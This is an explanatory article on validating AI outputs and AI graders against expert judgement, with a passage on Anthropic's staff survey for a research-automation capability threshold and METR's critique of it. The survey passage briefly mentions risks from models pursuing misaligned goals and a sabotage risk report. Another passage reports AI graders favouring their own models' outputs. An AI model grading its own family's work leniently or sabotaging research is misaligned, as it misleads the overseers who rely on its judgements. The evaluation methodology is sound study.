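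METR instead divided the AI models' acceptance rate by its human baseline of 68%. This is the same as Rogan and Gladen's correction with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 100%. It assumes that all the merged human changes were good and that maintainers never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a model with a raw rate of 34% would have a corrected score of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, instead of 50%.

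In the Remote Labor Index, an AI's work is accepted if it is at least as good as one freelancer's. The fair ceiling for the AI's acceptance rate is therefore how often a second freelancer's work would pass the same test, which may be well below 100%.

Using a human baseline also means accepting human failings. If the clinic's pharmacists often leave out the kidney warning, a system that leaves it out equally often will pass. Equal pass rates can also hide different risks, for example if the staff's failures are mostly clumsy wording and the system's are mostly wrong doses. A rule that no reply may contain a dangerous dose should therefore apply whatever the human rate is.

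It also matters which humans a model is compared with. The AI company Anthropic uses human scores to decide when a model's biological skills deserve attention, so reaching the threshold is a warning rather than a success. On a virology test, the threshold is the experts' average score of 22.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. On a genetic sequence design task that 57 people had also taken, Anthropic set one threshold at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the best score. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, exceeded the first but not the second.

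### A capability threshold decided by survey

Anthropic has also relied on expert judgement to decide whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for handling catastrophic risks, ties stronger safeguards to such thresholds. A model would cross one of them, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote Anthropic researcher. Anthropic would then have to make a case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models that pursue misaligned goals.

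In February 2026, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule this out, so the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The staff had to say whether there was a more than 50% chance that, within three months, better tooling and scaffolding (the software around the model) could turn it into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

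| Answer | Staff |
|---|---|
| Unlikely within three months | 11 |
| Likely with such improvements | 3 |
| Already possible | 2 |

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with a high opinion of the model, such as that it probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 of 16 and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

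Anthropic set no pass mark in advance. It expected a model at the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its teams, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive were responsible for the final decision. Anthropic said the case for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was weaker than for any earlier model, and it published a report on sabotage risks as a precaution.

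METR examined the survey when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report from the same month. Its strongest objection, in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), is to the answer options, the lowest of which was "<50% chance". A respondent who put the probability at 40% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box. This is a serious defect under the rule above. If wrongly clearing a model is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging it, Anthropic needs to be 90% sure that the model is below the threshold, and sixteen answers of "below 50%" can't establish that.

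METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, given its experience with trials of developer productivity. The survey's framing may also have influenced their answers. Its introduction described the survey as a main input on ruling the higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table of questions about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

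The follow-up went only to people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them, but it had only summaries of the conversations. Checking that respondents understood the question was sensible, since people who have different thresholds in mind aren't really disagreeing. But some of the other eleven, whom nobody asked, may have pictured too hard a threshold. Contacting all 16 would have tested for misunderstandings in both directions.

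One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this missing response as a negative one, and Anthropic was expected to correct its report. The correct count is fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. The sample is also small. Even if all 16 had said no and were a random sample of the technical staff, up to 17% of the staff could think otherwise, at 95% confidence.

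METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from the model automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, likewise accepted the release decision but thought the system behind it had broken down, because a staff survey had replaced formal tests.

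For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance with three months of work on scaffolding. That total of 5 of 18 is close to the 5 of 16 before the earlier follow-up. This time Anthropic reported the raw split without holding clarifying conversations, though it suspected such conversations would have lowered the numbers.

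By then the threshold had also changed. A model now met it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. A survey about entry-level staff could no longer be used to determine this directly. The main evidence was the Responsible Scaling Officer's qualitative judgement, based on contact with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to outsiders, and gave examples of the model's failures to illustrate it.

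Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, measures of how much it speeds up research, and external testing, but has no heading for a staff survey. It reports that METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment of low risk. Commenting on the company's August risk report, Mowshowitz noted that the threshold definitions had become more detailed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he writes that he expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A developer could make such a change easier to judge by publishing, before the next assessment, the survey question, the answer options, the rule for follow-ups and the split that would count as crossing.

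## AI graders on the panel

The clinic could give some of its grading to an AI model, which would grade each reply within seconds. The clinic would first have to find out whether the model grades as well as an expert. This is hard when experts disagree, because there is no answer key to check the model against, and a model that matches one expert will often contradict another.

### GDPval's automated grader

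GDPval's experimental AI grader is based on GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues measured its agreement with individual experts at 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between experts on the same measure.

The five-point gap between the AI grader and the experts grows when agreement is corrected for chance. If chance agreement is 52%, as calculated earlier for the best model's results, the experts' corrected agreement is 0.39 and the AI grader's is (0.657 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.29. The AI grader's agreement beyond chance is therefore about a quarter lower than the experts'.

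An AI grader and an expert who agree with a panel equally often might not be interchangeable, because agreement rates don't show whether a grader's errors are mostly wrong acceptances or wrong rejections. Suppose a panel accepts 160 of 200 replies. A substitute pharmacist rejects ten replies that the panel accepted and accepts ten that it rejected. An AI grader accepts 20 that the panel rejected and agrees on the rest. Both agree with the panel 90% of the time. The pharmacist's pass rate is 80%, the same as the panel's, but the AI grader's is 90%, and it accepts half of the 40 replies the panel rejected.

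GDPval's AI grader may favour models from OpenAI, the company that built it. The grader agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Philipp and colleagues found such favouritism when AI models graded German flashcard answers. Four of the five models that graded their own answers marked them correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than AI graders from other model families did. The fifth was stricter with its own answers. A company that grades its model with a related one can't remove this bias by grading more outputs.

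GDPval's AI grader cannot grade some tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from AI grading, including some that need internet access or a programming language other than Python. They still recommend human experts and do not consider the AI grader a full substitute for them.

A fair comparison also depends on whom the AI grader has to agree with. Suppose every expert is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two experts agree on 68% of outputs, but one expert agrees with the majority of three others on 74%, because the majority makes fewer mistakes. An AI grader exactly as good as an expert would look better than the experts if the clinic compared its 74% agreement with the majority to the experts' 68% agreement with each other.

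In Philipp and colleagues' study, the best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' majority. This should be compared with the 0.71 that a single physician had with the majority of the other nine, rather than with the average of 0.61 between two physicians. GDPval avoids mixing the two kinds of comparison by measuring both AI and human agreement against individual experts.

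### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this like-for-like comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. At least three people and the AI grader judge the same 50 to 100 outputs. The test then has five steps:

1. Set one expert aside.
2. For each output, count how many of the remaining experts agree with the AI grader, and how many agree with the expert who was set aside.
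3. Calculate the share of outputs on which the AI grader does at least as well as that expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the AI grader. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Subtract an allowance from the expert's share, because human grading costs more, and check whether the AI grader's share is significantly higher than the result. For experts, the allowance is 20 percentage points.
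5. Repeat this for every expert. The AI grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the clinic leaves the pharmacist off the panel and compares her with an AI grader on 100 answers. They give the same verdict on 80. On another six, the two doctors disagree, so the pharmacist and the AI grader each match one doctor. On the last 14, the doctors side with the AI grader five times and with the pharmacist nine times. The AI grader's share is 91% and the pharmacist's is 95%. The allowance lowers the pharmacist's share to 75%, so the AI grader succeeds. It would have succeeded even if the doctors had sided with it on only two of the 14. A clinic testing a safety criterion should choose a smaller allowance.

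Whether AI graders passed depended heavily on which quality they were grading. One dataset contained experts' ratings of AI replies to queer teenagers on ten qualities. All six models tested did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other qualities, and they struggled with completeness. These models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, but the clinic should still test each criterion separately, since a pass on accuracy is weak evidence of a pass on completeness.

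Calderon and colleagues also proved that the ideal AI grader under this test always matches the majority verdict. If the panel has more family doctors than emergency physicians, an AI grader that never requires an answer to mention urgent symptoms could therefore do very well.

The original test requires the same people to grade the whole sample. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human verdicts for each output, replaces one with the AI grader's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by less than 10% of the human disagreement. If three humans have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha must be above 0.56. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the outputs shows whether the result could be due to chance.

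Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 35% of the 201 model-dataset pairings passed, and with each model's best prompt, 47% did. They could check the test itself on one set of images that had known correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

In simulations with two groups of graders who had different standards, an AI grader that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group if both views matter. The allowance also grows with human disagreement, so an AI grader that answers at random can pass once human alpha falls below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend a human alpha of at least 0.2. The three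 psychiatrists had an alpha of −0.20 for boundaries, so a pass on that quality would be uninformative.

### When several verdicts are defensible

Both tests use a single verdict from each expert, even when the expert thinks either verdict would be reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this can lead evaluators to choose the wrong AI grader. Suppose a rubric requires a "complete" reply, and the pharmacist and the AI grader would both rate a reply without the kidney warning as "could pass or fail" if they had that option. Forced to choose, the pharmacist fails it and the AI grader passes it. The comparison then records a disagreement, although their ratings would have matched.

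The researchers instead ask graders for every verdict they consider defensible. For each output, the researchers calculate the share of graders who included each verdict, then average the squared differences between these shares and the AI grader's.

Suppose ten experts must each choose one verdict, and they split six to four on each of two replies. For the first reply, all ten consider both verdicts defensible, so the shares are 1.0 for a pass and 1.0 for a fail. For the second, six would defend only a pass and four only a fail, so the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. An AI grader that considers only a pass defensible has shares of 1.0 and 0. Its error is (0² + 1²) / 2 = 0.5 on the first reply and (0.4² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.16 on the second. The error is larger on the first reply because the grader missed that every expert also considers a fail defensible, even though they would all accept its pass.

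Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models on eleven rating tasks. On jobs such as content filtering, AI graders chosen by the usual single-verdict method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method. The extra question also helps the clinic when it uses no AI grader. The clinic needs clearer criteria if an expert gives the first reply, and a ruling from the medical director if an expert gives the second.

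### Panels of AI graders

A clinic that doesn't trust one AI grader might use several and let them vote. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tried this with four AI graders, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question rather than answer with unjustified confidence.

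Two independent clinicians graded 50 of the 200 replies without seeing the AI graders' verdicts. The stricter clinician accepted 52% and the other accepted 70%. The four AI graders accepted between 66% and 84%. All four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician.

A panel of four can tie, and the rule for handling ties affected how closely the panel matched the stricter clinician, who rejected 24 of the 50 replies.

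| Rule for the four AI graders | Accepted, of the 24 the clinician rejected | Rejected, of the 26 the clinician accepted | Kappa with the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two acceptances are enough (ties pass) | 16 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Three acceptances needed (ties fail) | 12 | 3 | 0.39 |
| All four must accept | 8 | 3 | 0.56 |

Grok 4.3 alone did about as well as the unanimous panel, with a kappa of 0.55. With only 50 replies, the margins of error overlap too much to tell which rule is best.

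Unanimity among the AI graders didn't help more because they shared errors. Individually, they accepted 17, 16, 12 and 9 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician rejected. All four accepted eight of the same replies, compared with about two if their errors were independent. Some of these eight may reflect a more lenient standard rather than a mistake. Of the 31 replies that all four AI graders accepted, the stricter clinician accepted 23 and the other clinician accepted 26.

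The test replies were also imperfect, because Afrasyab found that 14 of the 33 different prompts behind them were still answerable after the cut. But the AI graders were more lenient on clinical questions where important information really was missing.

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that AI graders shared a preference that led them to disagree with experts. In the study, 105 researchers compared anonymous literature reviews, some by people and some by AI systems, on five questions. The team compared these experts' choices with those of an AI grader, Qwen3-235B, and measured how often that grader agreed with a second one, DeepSeek-V3.2.

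| Question | Two experts | Two AI graders | AI grader and expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 83% | 78% | 59% |
| Claim support | 56% | 75% | 55% |
| Paper structure | 64% | 75% | 60% |
| Research suggestions | 56% | 74% | 62% |
| Overall usefulness | 86% | 75% | 61% |

On claim support and research suggestions, the AI grader agreed with experts about as often as experts agreed with each other. Those figures alone are not enough to show that it is a reasonable substitute for an expert, because on every question the experts ranked the human reviews first among ten sources and the AI grader ranked them eighth.

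Zhao and colleagues suspect that AI graders share a bias toward fluent, well-formatted writing and give too little weight to whether the citations support the claims. Adding more AI graders with the same bias would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Kohli measured this problem and found that nine AI graders were equivalent to about two independent ones. When Philipp and colleagues searched for the best panel among their AI graders, the best panel of five agreed with the physicians only slightly more than its best member did alone (a kappa of 0.695 compared with 0.694).

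Examples from experts helped more than extra votes. Zhao and colleagues gave the AI grader similar comparisons that experts had already judged, along with research suggestions from human-written reviews. The correlation between its ranking and the experts' ranking for overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The clinic could do the same with replies that its medical director has ruled on. Zhao and colleagues warn that an AI grader calibrated this way may also copy experts' preference for familiar styles and fashionable topics.

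### Clarifying a rubric without human verdicts

When AI graders disagree, the rubric may be unclear, and a model could rewrite it without taking up any expert's time. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in October in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as graders. The graders first applied each part of a rubric to a set of practice outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the parts they disagreed on most, sometimes adding examples of a pass and a fail. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other parts.

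Han and Kim compared the results on new outputs with existing human ratings, which they had not used for the rewriting. The table shows the change from the original rubric, with 95% intervals.

| Dataset | Agreement among AI graders (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval, 400 news summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench, 1,000 medical items | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
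| USR Topical-Chat, 360 chat items | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

After correction for the number of comparisons, the only reliable change from the original rubric was that AI graders agreed with each other more on SummEval after the targeted rewrite. The control rewrite did not have this effect, so the choice of which parts to rewrite mattered. On all three datasets, AI graders agreed with people slightly more after the control rewrite than after the targeted one, but these differences could be due to chance.

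A model that rewrites an ambiguous criterion has to pick one meaning, and without human verdicts it can't determine which one the experts intended. Suppose some AI graders treat "says when to seek help" as requiring a time limit, and others treat it as requiring a list of alarming symptoms. If the rewritten criterion requires a time limit, the AI graders will agree, but the emergency physician may have wanted the symptoms. Han and Kim therefore suggest using AI disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, and a few human verdicts or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

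The experiment tested only one round of rewriting, done by a model from the same family as three of the graders. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items, which would hide most of any effect. Because the human ratings are noisy, a small improvement in agreement with people could also have gone unnoticed.

### Prompts, repetition and cost

More elaborate grading procedures don't necessarily help. The RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares five grading methods across five models and four expert-graded benchmarks. Giving the model a single rubric worked best and reduced the error in its scores by 9 to 25 percentage points. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria and automatically optimising the prompt both did consistently worse. Grading item by item may help small models or suit long rubrics. A clinic may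 still want a verdict on each criterion to see why a reply failed, but it shouldn't assume that this makes the AI grader more accurate.

AI graders can give different verdicts on the same pair of responses. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, choose between the same two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. A majority vote needed 11 repetitions to have a 95% probability of matching the result of all 50 trials. The responses were deliberately close in quality. Their order also varied, so some reversals came from a tendency to choose whichever response appeared first.

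Newer models' scores still vary between runs. When Han and Kim had models repeat their grading, Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always gave the same score, while GPT-6 Luna's scores for news summaries differed between two runs about a quarter of the time. Averaging repeated scores reduces this variation but does not remove a consistent bias.

The strongest argument for AI graders is that they are cheap and fast. Han and Kim collected 129,770 AI responses in about a day for $237, roughly a fifth of a cent each, whereas a single GDPval comparison took an expert more than an hour. Dev and colleagues found that in several cases the single-rubric method was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. AI graders therefore make it practical to grade every output instead of a sample, and to regrade all of them whenever the rubric changes.

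### Dividing the work

If false acceptances are the main worry, the clinic can use AI graders to screen out the obvious failures and leave the rest to experts. In Afrasyab's study, both clinicians also rejected all six replies that the four AI graders unanimously rejected. With only six such replies, though, the true share of unanimous rejections that are wrong could be as high as 39%. The AI graders' unanimous acceptances were less trustworthy, since the stricter clinician rejected eight of those 31 replies. Screening saves the most work when most outputs fail. If the clinic's system is right 80% of the time, experts still have to read at least 80% of all replies, unless the AI graders also reject good ones.

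Disagreement among AI graders can also flag replies on which experts are likely to disagree. The AI graders in Afrasyab's study were divided on 13 of the 50 replies. The published acceptance rates imply that the two clinicians disagreed on at least six of those 13 and at most seven of the other 37. The clinic could send replies that divide the AI graders, plus a random sample of the others, to three experts and everything else to one. It shouldn't rely on an AI grader to abstain on uncertain cases. In Philipp and colleagues' study, seven of the nine AI graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer, and two of the strongest never abstained.

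AI graders can help estimate a system's pass rate if experts grade a random subset without seeing the AI verdicts. In Afrasyab's study, Grok 4.3 accepted 72% of all the replies it graded, but 66% of the 50 that the clinicians graded. The PPI++ formula starts with the stricter clinician's acceptance rate of 52% and adds λ × (72% − 66%). The weight λ that gives the most precise estimate for these data is about 0.6, so the estimated pass rate is 56%, which is 16 points below the rate from Grok's grades alone.

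The gain in precision depends on the correlation *r* between the AI grader's verdicts and the expert's. No matter how many more outputs the AI grader judges, *n* expert verdicts can't give more precision than *n* / (1 − *r*²) would give without the AI grader. For Grok and the stricter clinician, *r* is about 0.58, so 50 expert verdicts are worth at most 75. With a correlation of 0.9, they could be worth up to 263.
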